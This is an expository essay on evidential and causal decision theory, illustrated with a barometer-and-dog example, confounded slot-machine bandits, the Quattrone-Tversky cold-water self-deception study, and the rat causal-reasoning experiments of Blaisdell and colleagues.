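P(sun | ache, press) = P(sun | ache, no press) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

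On a day without an ache, the chance of sun is 0.82, again whether or not the dog presses. The ache screens off the press from the pressure. Counting the biscuit, pressing is worth 0.28 and not pressing 0.18 on an aching day, while on any other day they are worth 0.92 and 0.82. An EDT dog that notices whether its joints ache therefore always presses and gets the biscuit, as a CDT dog does. Vassend explains that the tickle lies on the path between the common cause and the act, so conditioning on it works as well as conditioning on the common cause.

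Not every hidden influence produces a feeling, so Eells made the argument more general. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person smoke only by giving them beliefs and desires that make smoking the best choice. A person who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the lesion from their choice. Philosophers call this knowledge a "metatickle". Jeffrey's version relies on the beliefs and desires the agent has at the end of deliberation, since the agent acts on those.

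The defence fails if the agent can't detect the influence. A dog that doesn't notice its ache can use only the figures of 0.26 and 0.74, so under EDT it should refuse the biscuit.

It can also fail when the agent does feel the urge. Stern describes a predictor who considers both a person's inclination and whether the person follows it. Knowing the inclination then removes only part of the correlation. The dog would have the same problem if low pressure weakened its self-control. Suppose that on aching days it presses 90% of the time when the pressure is low but only 50% of the time when the pressure is high. Pressing is then a further sign of low pressure. The chance of sun on an aching day is 0.15 if the dog presses and 0.39 if it resists, so an EDT dog again refuses the biscuit.

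Pearl's example of the doctor's visit has the same weak point. If serious illness also makes people more anxious about a given symptom, without their noticing, then deciding to go is evidence of serious illness even for a man who knows his symptoms. EDT still counts that evidence against going.

### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know its final beliefs and desires. Brian Skyrms explained this with a model of deliberation in which an agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently looks better. Huttegger presents the model using Newcomb's problem, but the dog and its biscuit can also illustrate it.

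Let p be the dog's probability that it will press, and let g be the gap between P(sun | no press) and P(sun | press), which starts at 0.48. When g is below 0.1, the value of the biscuit, pressing looks better and p rises, and when g is above 0.1, p falls. Skyrms also assumed that g shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, reasoning that a dog that is sure what it will do learns nothing by doing it.

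Suppose the dog starts out undecided. The gap is large, so p falls, and the gap shrinks with it. When the gap reaches 0.1, p stops falling, still above zero. If p fell any further, the biscuit would outweigh the gap and p would rise again. The dog therefore remains nearly sure, but never certain, that it will leave the button alone. It ends up pressing only if it starts out close to certain that it will. Skyrms concluded that deliberation does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT.

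Eells replied by adding the agent's sense of urgency to the model. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of the agent's preferences, so adding it amounts to a new decision theory. Huttegger instead drops the assumption that deliberation ends in certainty about the act. In the revised model, g shrinks as the agent learns about its own inclinations, whichever act it is leaning toward, and does not increase again. Eventually g falls below 0.1. After that, p rises toward 1, and the dog presses from almost any starting point.

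In the model, reflection removes the whole correlation, an assumption that critics of the tickle defence dispute. A dog that can't feel its joints could reflect indefinitely and still have a gap of 0.48. Huttegger accepts that the reconciliation doesn't hold in every case, and says the remaining conflicts arise when the agent expects not to be fully effective. A dog that expected its urges to override its reasoning would presumably be such an agent.

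### Cases with no confounder to condition on

The tickle defence works by finding a confounder and conditioning on it. Vassend's objection, published in *Ergo* in 2022, concerns decisions that have no confounder. The owner of the unreliable computer in the previous section believed that leaving it alone would change nothing and that meddling would make things worse, and these two beliefs conflict under EDT.

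The proof uses the fact that the overall probability that the computer works is an average of its probabilities given each possible act, weighted by how likely the acts are. If leaving the computer alone gives exactly the overall probability, and every kind of meddling gives less, the average falls below the overall probability it must equal. Vassend does not require the owner to have probabilities for his own acts, only that some assignment of them would fit his other beliefs. The two claims can both be true if the owner is certain to leave the computer alone, because meddling then has no weight in the average, but this exception is little help to someone who is still deciding.

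Vassend considers two replies besides the one in the previous section, that EDT still picks the right act. One is to give the act its own variable in the graph, as with the barometer's button. Leaving the computer alone then comes out best using ordinary conditional probabilities. Vassend answers that the owner can fill in those probabilities only by comparing the undisturbed computer with the disturbed one, which takes two probability distributions, and that EDT gives no reason to keep two. Also, if evidential theorists may use causal reasoning to choose their conditional probabilities, they could set P(sun | press) to 0.5 for the aching dog and would not need the tickle defense.

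The other reply is that leaving the computer alone raises the chance that it works, contrary to the claim that doing so changes nothing. Suppose the computer fails about once every three weeks, so the owner puts the chance of a trouble-free week at 2/3. Under EDT, his overall probability has to be lower than that, because it accounts for the chance that he will meddle. Vassend finds it strange that the owner has to estimate how likely he is to meddle before he can match his overall probability to the computer's record.

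This reply seems better than Vassend allows. The record comes from weeks when nobody meddled, so 2/3 is the right probability given that nobody meddles. Papineau attached the same proviso to the barometer.

### When the agent already knows an effect of its choice

Instead of looking for a tickle, an agent can treat its act as an intervention, as Meek and Glymour proposed. In the smoking case, this removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so the decision to smoke is no longer evidence of cancer. The oracle in the previous section undermines this method by foretelling the barometer reading. Stern explains why foreknowledge has this effect and gives cases closer to the smoking lesion.

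In one example, smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a would-be smoker that his lungs will blacken. If he treats smoking as an intervention, it gives him no further evidence about whether he will get cancer, so he may as well smoke if he enjoys it. Stern then adds a gene that also blackens the lungs but protects against cancer by a separate route. If the man doesn't smoke, something else must blacken his lungs, which makes it more likely that he has the gene. Abstaining is now evidence of a lower cancer risk, although it can't give him the gene.

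In causal modeling, the blackened lungs are a collider, a common effect of two variables. Learning that a collider has occurred makes its causes informative about each other, even if they were independent before. For example, someone with food poisoning who learns that lunch was safe has more reason to suspect dinner. An intervention is independent of everything it doesn't affect only if the agent has learned nothing about its effects.

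Stern credits the following case to Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. A homeowner looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees her door broken tomorrow morning. She can kick it down now, which would hurt her foot. If she does, the kick explains the broken door, and her chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000. If she doesn't, and only a burglar would otherwise break the door, a burglary is certain. The kick therefore has the higher expected value conditional on intervening, even though it doesn't influence the burglar.

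Stern's rule of treating a foretold fact as though someone had set it from outside restores the causal verdict here too. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not the homeowner kicks the door, so she avoids hurting her foot. But this discards information, because someone who foresees her door broken should worry more about burglars. The method is better suited to comparing acts than to forming beliefs. It is also incomplete when the foreknowledge is vague. If the oracle says that the lungs will blacken but not how badly, several outside influences would fit, and they can give different probabilities. Stern takes no stand on whether the homeowner should refrain from kicking the door.

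### Judging decision theories by their results

Arguments like these mostly test a theory's verdicts against intuition. Sjölander proposes an explicit measure of performance instead, using structural equations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random term that stands for everything else. For the lesion case, the equations for smoking and cancer are

smoking := f(lesion, other influences on smoking)

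cancer := g(lesion, smoking, other influences on cancer)

In Sjölander's model, an agent is one complete set of values for the random terms, and a population is a distribution over such sets. Two more variables represent the decision theory an agent follows and the agent's beliefs about the system, so the model separates what the agent believes from what is true.

The measure is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow a given theory, perhaps through education. In a population of dogs that don't notice their aching joints, the average would be 0.6 if every dog followed CDT, since every dog would press and get a biscuit, and 0.5 if every dog followed EDT.

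Sjölander also introduces "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximizes its own expected utility from an act instead of the population's average. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be worse off, with the better result worth 1 and the worse 0. Everybody smokes under CDT, for an average utility of 0.6, whereas only the 60% who benefit smoke under personal decision theory, which raises the average to 1.

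Sjölander proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, and that CDT does at least as well as EDT. Both results assume that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows.

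The assumption that agents have correct beliefs is much stronger for some agents than for others. A CDT agent needs to know an average effect, which a randomised trial can estimate, while a follower of personal decision theory needs to know exactly how each act would turn out for them, including the act they don't choose. Anyone who knows that has no uncertainty about the outcome, so the result is better read as an upper limit on performance than as advice.

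In this model, if the lesion doesn't affect people's beliefs or which theory they follow, it can influence smoking only among people who follow none of these theories. The correlation between smoking and cancer then comes from those people, so an EDT agent who abstains because smokers get more cancer is relying on data about people who don't decide the way it does.

### A casino that exploits its customers' inclinations

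An urge can also be useful evidence. If the owner sees her dog heading for the button, she should put the chance of sun at 0.26 and call off the picnic. The dog's wish to press the button helps her predict the weather, even though holding the dog back would not improve it.

An urge can also carry information about the choice it prompts. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, describes a greedy casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time, independently of the gamblers' state. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking together determine which machine the gambler is drawn to. The casino knows this, though the gamblers don't, and sets the chances of winning accordingly.

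| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning at the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | off | machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| sober | blinking | machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| drunk | off | machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time at either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, which state inspectors check by paying random customers to play a machine chosen at random. These customers win 30% of the time at either machine, so the casino passes. Neither the observed rates nor the experimental rates give any reason to prefer one machine over the other.

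Putting the two sets of figures together does. Half of the customers whom the inspectors send to machine 2 were drawn to it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. For the whole group to win 30% of the time, the half who were drawn to machine 1 must win at a rate r such that

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × r = 0.30

so r = 0.45. The same holds with the machines exchanged. A gambler should therefore notice which machine attracts them and play the other one, which triples their chance of winning. In symbols, the rule is to choose the act a that maximizes E(Y_a | X = x), where x is the first inclination and Y_a is the payout that would follow from playing a. This expression conditions on the inclination as an observation and treats the final act as an intervention.

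Bareinboim and colleagues tested the idea in 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. They measured regret, the winnings lost compared with a player who could see both hidden factors. A standard learning algorithm that ignored inclinations had an average regret of about 150 and did no better than guessing. One that took them into account had a regret of 11, which fell to about 1 when it could also use the records of ordinary gamblers.

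In their other set of payouts, the free choices favor machine 1 and the experiment favors machine 2. Gamblers who choose freely win 40% of the time at machine 1 and 15% at machine 2, whereas under random assignment the rates are 35% and 37.5%. Someone going by the free choices would always play machine 1 and win 35% of the time, while someone going by the experiment would always play machine 2 and win 37.5%. But people drawn to machine 1 would win 60% of the time at machine 2, and people drawn to machine 2 would win 30% of the time at machine 1. Gamblers who always go against their inclination win 45% of the time overall.

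Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy that uses the inclination is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because a policy that receives the inclination as an input can still ignore it. The two policies tie when no hidden factor affects both the inclination and the payout. They also tie in the case of the dog's button. The dog's urge gives information about the weather, but pressing doesn't affect the weather, so the urge can't help the dog decide whether to press, although it does help the owner decide about the picnic.

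### The paradox of inevitable regret

A gambler who decides to go against an inclination might seem to have formed a new inclination, and so to have a reason to switch back. *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret* (Pearl, 2010) examines this problem with an extreme version of the same figures. Researchers assign 200 students at random to school A or school B, and half at each school pass the state exam. Another 200 students choose for themselves, 100 for each school, and all fail. This could happen if school A neglects mathematics, school B neglects history, and students choose the school that lets them avoid their weaker subject.

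Joe is about to choose school A. Students like him who chose A all failed, and so did those who chose B. Half of the students assigned to B passed, and they must be the ones who would have chosen A, because those who would have chosen B must have failed. Joe should therefore go to B, where he has a 100% chance of passing based on the data. But he then reasons that this makes him a student who chooses B, and all of those students failed. He seems bound to regret either choice, so he might as well toss a coin.

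Pearl's solution is that the records describe students who hadn't seen the records when they chose. If Joe takes the records seriously, he is no longer like those students, and their failure rate at B need not apply to him. If he ignores the records because he thinks he is special, he is just like those students and will probably fail, but he faces no dilemma. So Joe should switch once, based on his first inclination. Pearl says we can't tell from the data whether he should switch again after thinking all this through.

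The gambler can stop after one switch for the same reason. The casino's figures link payouts to a gambler's first, unreflective attraction to a machine. They don't cover attractions revised after studying the odds. Similarly, the dog's urge to press predicts rain only while the ache causes it. If the dog learns to press every day for the biscuit, its pressing no longer depends on the air pressure, and an owner who sees it press should put the chance of sun at 0.5.

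## People who shift their own test result: the cold-water experiment

Psychologists have given real people a choice similar to the one in the smoking lesion thought experiment. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) let 38 undergraduates change a sign of their own health, though doing so could not change their health.

Each student held a forearm in a chest of cold circulating water for as long as they could bear it. The cover story, according to a 1993 release from the Stanford University News Service, was that the study concerned the effect of rapid temperature changes on heart rate after exercise. After this first trial, the experimenters told the students that the effect of exercise on cold tolerance could reveal an inborn heart condition that made life shorter and less pleasant (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010, *Self-deception as self-signalling*).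 They told some students that a bad heart increased tolerance and others that it decreased it. They also showed charts of how long people with each type of heart live. The students then spent a minute on an exercise bike and repeated the cold-water trial.

Giving the two groups opposite information was a good precaution. Exercise or having felt the water before might by itself change people's tolerance, but either effect would shift both groups in the same direction.

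Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had learned was healthy, and most denied trying to change it. According to Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), a popular account, 29 of the 38 students denied it, and 60% of those who denied it concluded that they had the healthy type of heart.

### The heart as a barometer

The causal graph has the same structure as the barometer's. Heart type influences both cold tolerance and lifespan, and effort influences only tolerance. Suppose the probabilities are also the same, with heart type in place of pressure, and a student has learned that a rise in tolerance indicates a healthy heart. If she keeps her arm in the water until she can't stand it and her time goes up, her chance of a long life is 0.82. If she was instead determined to beat her first time whatever her heart type, and could always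 do so, her chance is 0.5.

In practice, effort probably doesn't fully determine the result. A person can hold on for only so much longer by trying harder, so how long they last the second time still depends partly on how much the cold hurts. The result therefore keeps some of its value as evidence.

To cheat, a student who wanted her tolerance to rise had to put up with more pain, while one who wanted it to fall could take her arm out early, which disobeyed the instructions but spared her some discomfort. A shift in the first group is therefore better evidence that people will put up with pain to get good news about themselves.

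The same paper includes a voting study in which 315 students each read one of two theories about who decides an election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous student notes, describes an imaginary country with four million supporters of each party and four million independents. Under one theory the independents decide the result, and under the other the winner is the party that gets more of its supporters to vote. More students said they would vote under the second theory, where their own decision is a sign of what like-minded people will do, although one vote has the same effect under both. The notes include the objection that people may not do what they say they would in a hypothetical survey. The cold-water study avoids this problem because the students actually kept their arms in the water or took them out.

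### Were the students following evidential decision theory?

Under EDT, the students probably should not have tried to shift their results. As with the barometer's button, the agent has to condition on its act, which here is trying to shift the result. Students with either type of heart would like good news, so trying is little evidence of which type a student has. The chance of a long life is then about 0.5 whether or not the student tries, and the extra pain counts against trying.

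EDT could favor cheating if the student thought of the act as "keeping my arm in for ninety seconds" and ignored the effort it took. But she can feel how much the water hurts. If her heart affects her time only through the pain, this feeling works like the tickle in the smoking case. Once she knows how bad the pain was and how hard she tried, she learns nothing more about her heart from the number of seconds.

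At the Stanford colloquium that the release covers, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy defended the students' behavior as a second form of rationality. He compared them to Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save, and who did good works as a sign of having been chosen. Quattrone and Tversky had argued in 1985 that a Calvinist might even have a stronger motive for good behavior than a Catholic, because a single sin would show that he was not among the chosen. The comparison is apt, but it has the same difficulty as the cold-water experiment. If the saved and the damned want the sign equally, and do good works only to obtain it, the works no longer distinguish them.

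The naive indicator rule explains the shift more easily, since the students brought about the result that went with a healthy heart. Researchers had also reported that balding men had more heart disease. The likely explanation was that male hormones affected both baldness and heart disease, but at the same colloquium the philosopher Kent Bach suggested that some men might now start using a baldness treatment because of the correlation. A man who did this for the sake of his heart would have no reason to hide that motive from himself.

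The students' denials are harder to explain with the naive indicator rule. So is the finding that the few who admitted trying to influence the result were less confident in the diagnosis. Under that rule, forcing the reading shouldn't have affected their confidence. Their doubts suggest they understood that a forced reading is weaker evidence. But only about nine people admitted trying, and students who already doubted the diagnosis might have found it easier to admit to cheating.

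The remaining explanation is self-deception, in which a student tries to change her result, does not admit this to herself, and then treats the result as if she had only observed it. Amos Tversky said that people had to deny the attempt to themselves to conclude that their hearts were healthy. Somebody who did not try to change the result could reasonably infer a healthy heart from a longer time, so the student's mistake is her belief that she did not try.

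The students could also have been deceiving the experimenter. They had agreed to keep their arms in the water until the pain was too much, so admitting that they had done otherwise would have meant admitting that they had spoiled the test. Someone who lied about this would naturally claim to trust the result as well. The 60% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 deniers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 76%, so it is unclear whether most deniers in a larger group would have believed that they had good hearts.

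### One belief or two?

Quattrone and Tversky made the stronger claim that many of the students believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. They used a definition of self-deception from the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, which requires a person to hold two contradictory beliefs at once and have a motive to stay unaware of one of them.

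The philosopher Alfred Mele argues in *Real Self-Deception* (1998) that we don't need the second belief to explain what the students did. He accepts that many of them tried to shift their tolerance and that most of the denials were sincere. But he thinks it is enough to suppose that they wanted a healthy heart and believed that a shift in the right direction would be evidence of one. This could lead them to try, and the same wish could lead them to believe that they weren't trying. Mele gives the example of a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, while believing that she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. We don't have to suppose that she knows the real reason at some deeper level.

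Mele does accept Quattrone and Tversky's explanation of how the students keep their false belief. Most people think they can't control their pain threshold, so a student whose time in the cold water has changed can easily suppose that it changed by itself.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that motivation can't explain as much as this account claims. A wish can bias how somebody interprets evidence, they argue, but these students manufactured the evidence. Whatever made them hold on longer had to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they needed to last. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the students had a second belief. People adjust their grip on a wet glass by registering how much it slips, and few people would say that they hold an unconscious belief about friction.

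Their own model divides the mind into a part that chooses actions and a part that interprets them. An action has its ordinary value plus "diagnostic utility", which is the pleasure or pain of what the action seems to reveal about a trait that the person can't observe directly. For the cold water,

total value of x seconds = value of x seconds in the water + λ × Σ v(type) × P(type | x)

where v is how good it would feel to discover that one has a given type of heart, and λ is the weight of such feelings. Suppose the healthy type has a v of 1 and the other type 0, and that the extra pain of beating one's first time costs 0.2. A student who takes the result at face value puts the chance of a healthy heart at 0.9 after a rise and 0.1 after a fall. The rise is worth 0.8λ more as news, so she holds on if λ is above 0.25.

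Suppose she knows that she is forcing the result. A rise then leaves the chance of a healthy heart at 0.5, so it is no longer good news. But if a fall would still indicate a chance of only 0.1, holding on remains worth 0.4λ more than giving up, so she holds on if λ is above 0.5, purely to avoid the bad news. This fits the authors' claim that people who recognize their own self-deception may continue it even though it no longer convinces them.

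The formula resembles EDT because it conditions on the action. But an EDT agent wants a long life and treats the news as information about whether it will get one, while the model counts the feeling produced by the news as a benefit in itself. Holding on causes that feeling, so a CDT agent could also hold on if it cared enough about feeling reassured and expected holding on to reassure it. The shift in tolerance alone therefore doesn't show which decision rule a student was using.

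### Experiments in which people do separate seeing from doing

Other studies suggest that people draw this distinction quite well when somebody points out the intervention. In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, a conference paper that preceded their 2005 journal article, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) tested whether people mentally remove the arrows into a variable when they imagine changing it.

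In their first experiment, 238 students at the University of Texas at Austin read a set of statements. In one version, A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D has definitely occurred. The students had to say whether A would have occurred if B had not. Deleting the arrow from A to B gives the answer yes, because the absence of B is then no evidence about A. Of the students who read this version, 79% said yes, compared with only 36% of those who read the same statements in the form "if A then B", with no mention of causes.

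A simpler experiment is closer to the barometer case. Researchers told 78 students at Brown University that all rocketships have two components, A and B, and that A causes B to operate. When asked whether A would still operate if B were not operating, 68% said yes. This rose to 89% when the question said B was *prevented* from operating. The first wording leaves open why B is not working, so a student could reasonably suspect that A has failed, just as a low barometer reading suggests low pressure. The second wording rules this out. Nearly all the students also said that B would stop if A did, so they weren't treating the components as unconnected.

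Some of the other comparisons had far fewer participants. In one, a beam of light splits in two and each half can activate a robot. 55% of students said the original beam would have been shone if one half had not struck its solar panel. The figure rose to 75% when the question explicitly said that a lead barrier blocked that half. Each percentage comes from about 20 students, so one student changes it by about five percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The rocketship result is better evidence that the wording matters.

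The experimenters told these students what caused what. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) tested whether people can make the same distinction using what they have learned from data. In four experiments, participants first learned about a system only by observing it, then predicted what would follow if an event in it had merely happened or if somebody had brought it about. Their predictions differed between the two cases and depended on both the direction of causation and the strength of the relationships.

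This task is harder than the rocketship question because a person has to remember how common high pressure is, as well as know that forcing the needle cuts it off from the pressure. The question mentions only the needle, but the answer depends on both. If pressure is high on 70% of days instead of half, the chance of sun after someone forces the needle is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009), extended the idea to people's own choices. In the first two of their four experiments, participants based their choices on the causal structure of a scenario, not on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated a choice much as they treated an intervention. This is how a CDT agent would choose. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss self-deception as a case where such reasoning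 goes wrong.

Hypothetical questions are useful here because the experimenter can change one word, such as "prevented", and leave everything else the same. But they also make the intervention easier to recognize. Students who answer the rocketship question are told that somebody has intervened, and they have nothing to gain from overlooking it. In the cold-water experiment, the students had to notice their own intervention, and noticing it would have given them a reason to doubt some good news.

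### Losing track of one's own effort

If self-deception depends on treating one's own action as an observation, it should be harder when the action is easy to see. Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Hagmayer tested this in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010). They asked participants to track dots as quickly as they could and told them that going fast indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence, a counterpart to the two stories about the heart. Across four experiments, they found self-deception only when performance feedback was vague rather than precise. If the naive indicator rule were the whole explanation, precise feedback should have made cheating easier, because people would have known exactly how far to move the result.

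The closest later test of the cold-water result is *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014), by the same three researchers, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman. They linked women's pain tolerance to the future quality of their skin. The women changed their tolerance in the direction that promised good skin, but their ratings of their own effort indicated the opposite. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, which linked people's performance in a search for hidden pictures to self-control. These results make it less likely that the original finding was due to the particular 38 students and cover story used. But both experiments rely on people's reports of their own effort, so they don't fully rule out that participants were misleading the experimenter.

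Fernbach and his colleagues explain the pattern with a "mixed belief" model, in which people divide their belief between two accounts of an action. In one they chose it freely, and in the other it resulted from something outside their conscious control. They can then shift the weight towards whichever account suits them. The barometer's numbers show how much this could be worth. If w is the probability that a student gives, after seeing her time go up, to having forced the rise herself, then

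P(long life) = 0.82 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

Someone who fully admits forcing it gets 0.5. With w at 0.25 she gets 0.74, so she can admit some doubt and still keep three quarters of the good news.

A large shift should be harder to explain away than a small one. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's results were consistent with this when they paid people to categorize items and repeatedly assess their own performance. Financial incentives changed how much participants deceived themselves, and those who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident.

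## Rats that switch on the predictive tone themselves

Michael Waldmann, whose experiments with Hagmayer tested whether people can distinguish observing an event from causing it, also helped to design a version for rats. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) asked whether a rat that had learned a predictive signal only by observation would rely on it less after producing the signal itself. They used a barometer to illustrate the difference between observing a signal and producing it.

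For six days, hungry rats went through three kinds of trial, four of each per day. In the first, a light flashed and then a tone sounded, each for 10 seconds. In the second, the light flashed and then sugar water arrived in a food trough. In the third, a noise and the sugar water came at the same time. The light corresponds to the air pressure, the tone to the reading, and the sugar water to the weather. The noise is more like the thermostat's dial, because it leads directly to the outcome.

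For the test, the researchers added an unfamiliar bar to the chamber. Each time a rat pressed it, the tone played for 10 seconds in that rat's chamber and in the one next door, where a second rat had a bar that did nothing. Both rats therefore heard the same tones at the same times, but only one had caused them. For other pairs, the bar played the noise instead. The next day, each rat switched to the other role and the other sound. The researchers counted how often a rat poked its nose into the food trough during a sound, since a rat that expects food checks the trough more often.

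### What each kind of learner should expect

A rat that only stores associations links the tone to the light and the light to the food. Hearing the tone brings the light to mind, which brings the food to mind. Neither link records what caused the tone, so such a rat should look for food equally often whether or not it pressed the bar.

A rat that treats its press as an atomic intervention should look for food less after making the tone than after merely hearing it, because a tone it made is no evidence that the light came on. With the barometer's numbers, its chance of food would be 0.82 after merely hearing the tone and 0.5 after making it. After the noise, the chance would be 0.82 whether or not the rat made it, as with the thermostat. EDT and CDT agree here, as they do about the barometer's button.

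The noise also tests a simpler explanation, that the rats didn't expect food after pressing a bar because they had never got food that way. If so, they should also look for food less after making the noise.

The predictions depend on two assumptions about the rats. The first is that they combine what they learned about the light and the tone with what they learned about the light and the food, and so expect food when they hear the tone. In training, the tone and the food both followed the light, but never on the same trial, so a rat that remembered exactly which events occurred together would take the tone as a sign of no food. Blaisdell and colleagues kept the two apart to stop the rats from learning a direct link between them. They relied on earlier evidence that rats first combine separate pairings and only after many trials learn that one of the events is missing. The second assumption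 is that the rat thinks it may have missed the light. The tone predicts food only because it is a sign of the light, so a rat that was sure no light had flashed should ignore the tone, whether the rat or the experimenter produced it.

### Less searching after a self-made tone

The researchers tested 32 rats and analysed data from 23, having excluded five for poking too little in training and lost the data from four others to equipment failure. Rats that made the tone poked their noses into the trough less often than rats that only heard it (p < 0.05), but there was no significant difference for the noise. The most important comparison is between these two effects, and the evidence that making the sound mattered more for the tone than for the noise is borderline (p = 0.05).

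Under the naive indicator rule, the rats should have pressed the bar to get the tone, but they apparently didn't. *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) reports an average of 21 presses when pressing made the tone and 19 when it did nothing. However, the rats didn't press significantly more for the noise either (18 against 11), although the noise had always come with food in training. Rats typically need 120 or more pairings before they will work for a signal of food, and these rats had only 24.

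The noise was linked to food directly and the tone only through the light, so pressing might disrupt indirect links. To check this, the researchers gave half of another 40 rats a causal chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. A rat that starts this sequence by switching on the tone should expect food as much as one that only hears the tone.

They also removed the light bulb before the test, because chain-trained rats in a pilot experiment hadn't responded reliably to the tone unless the bulb was gone. According to Dwyer and Burgess's *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?* (2011), the group later suggested that rats that could see the bulb was unlit knew the chain had been broken.

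The results partly matched the prediction. Between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, rats with common-cause training searched less if they had made the tone than if they had only heard it (p < 0.01), while chain-trained rats searched about equally in both cases. But that is when chain-trained rats should expect food. Rats with common-cause training should expect it during the tone, when the effect of pressing did not differ significantly between the two kinds of training. The chain-trained rats also searched relatively little even when they only heard the tone, so there was less room for pressing to reduce their searching. In a further experiment, chain-trained rats searched more than rats that had experienced the tone and the light separately, so they had learned something about the sequence.

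### Is the rat's own action special?

In 2008, Leising, Wong, Waldmann and Blaisdell replicated the main pattern and tested whether any other cause of the signal would have the same effect as a press. According to Burgess (2012), in *Associative analyses of reasoning-like behaviour in rats*, they presented a new tone just before the familiar signal. The rats should have searched less if they took the new tone as the cause of the signal, but they didn't. Leising and colleagues concluded that a rat may quickly come to treat its own action as a cause, but it has to learn that an outside event reliably produces the signal and is independent of the signal's usual cause.

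This distinction makes some sense. Someone who presses the barometer's button on a whim knows that the air pressure didn't make them do it, while a strange click before the needle moves might be due to the pressure. But Bowers and Timberlake (2018) criticise the assumption that rats would see a novel event as the cause of whatever follows it. If the rats never took the new tone as a cause, the result gives no evidence about whether actions are special.

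### Too busy to look for food

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a much simpler explanation, called response competition. A rat that has just pressed the bar to make a tone is some distance from the food trough. If it stays at the bar to press again or explore, it has less time to look for food, whether or not it expects any.

Blaisdell and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies in their supplement. First, rats that made the noise searched just as much as rats that only heard it, so a rat could clearly press the bar and then look for food. Second, the number of presses was similar whether or not pressing made the tone. The second reply is weak because the number of presses doesn't show when the rats pressed. Two rats could each press 20 times in a session, one mostly during the tones and the other mostly between them, and only the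 first would have less time to search while the tone was on.

Dwyer and colleagues therefore repeated two of the original experiments and recorded presses during the sounds. The rats searched little in the conditions where they pressed a lot. A press also reduced searching whatever the rats had learned beforehand, including when the sound had been paired directly with food. The experiments thus failed to reproduce the result that had answered the objection.

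This is good evidence that the two activities compete, but it doesn't explain why the original rats searched less after making the tone but not after making the noise. The noise might have drawn them away from the bar faster because it had been paired directly with food. But rats that only heard the sounds searched about equally for both, so there is no sign that the noise was more attractive. Dwyer and Burgess acknowledge they know of no experiment that directly tests whether competition can explain the original difference.

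Dwyer and Burgess also accept that competition doesn't rule out reasoning. In an example from Clayton and Dickinson, wet windows are normally a sign of rain and so a reason to bring in the washing. A person who has turned on a sprinkler by the front windows can't be collecting the washing at the back of the house at the same time, but may still understand that it is dry. Dwyer and Burgess prefer the simpler explanation because of Morgan's Canon, a principle from 1894 that psychologists should not credit an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain its behaviour.

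It isn't always clear which explanation is simpler. Kutlu and Schmajuk simulated the rats' results with an existing model that contains only associations. But the model combines several mechanisms, and researchers can work out its predictions only by running extensive simulations. Dwyer and Burgess themselves ask whether many low-level processes are really simpler than a few high-level ones.

### Giving the signal another known cause

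Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, tried to reduce the competition to see whether signs of reasoning would then appear. In their three experiments, some rats learned that one sound led to a second sound and, separately, to food. Other rats learned that the second sound led to the first, which led to food. The tests measured how much the rats searched during the second sound. Burgess gives the details in her thesis.

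In the first experiment, with 32 rats, the bar withdrew as soon as a rat pressed it, so the rat could not press it during the sound. Rats still searched less after a press than when the sound came by itself (p = 0.003), and the drop was similar for both kinds of training. Burgess suggests that the bar's arrival and removal may have distracted the rats.

In the second experiment, the rats were already familiar with the bar, having learned before the test that pressing it produced the second sound. This should have made the press a well-established alternative cause of the sound. If rats reason about causes, those with common-cause training should have searched less after a press. But pressing had no detectable effect among the 53 rats analyzed, whether the bar was familiar or new. This suggests that the drop in the first experiment occurred because the bar was new.

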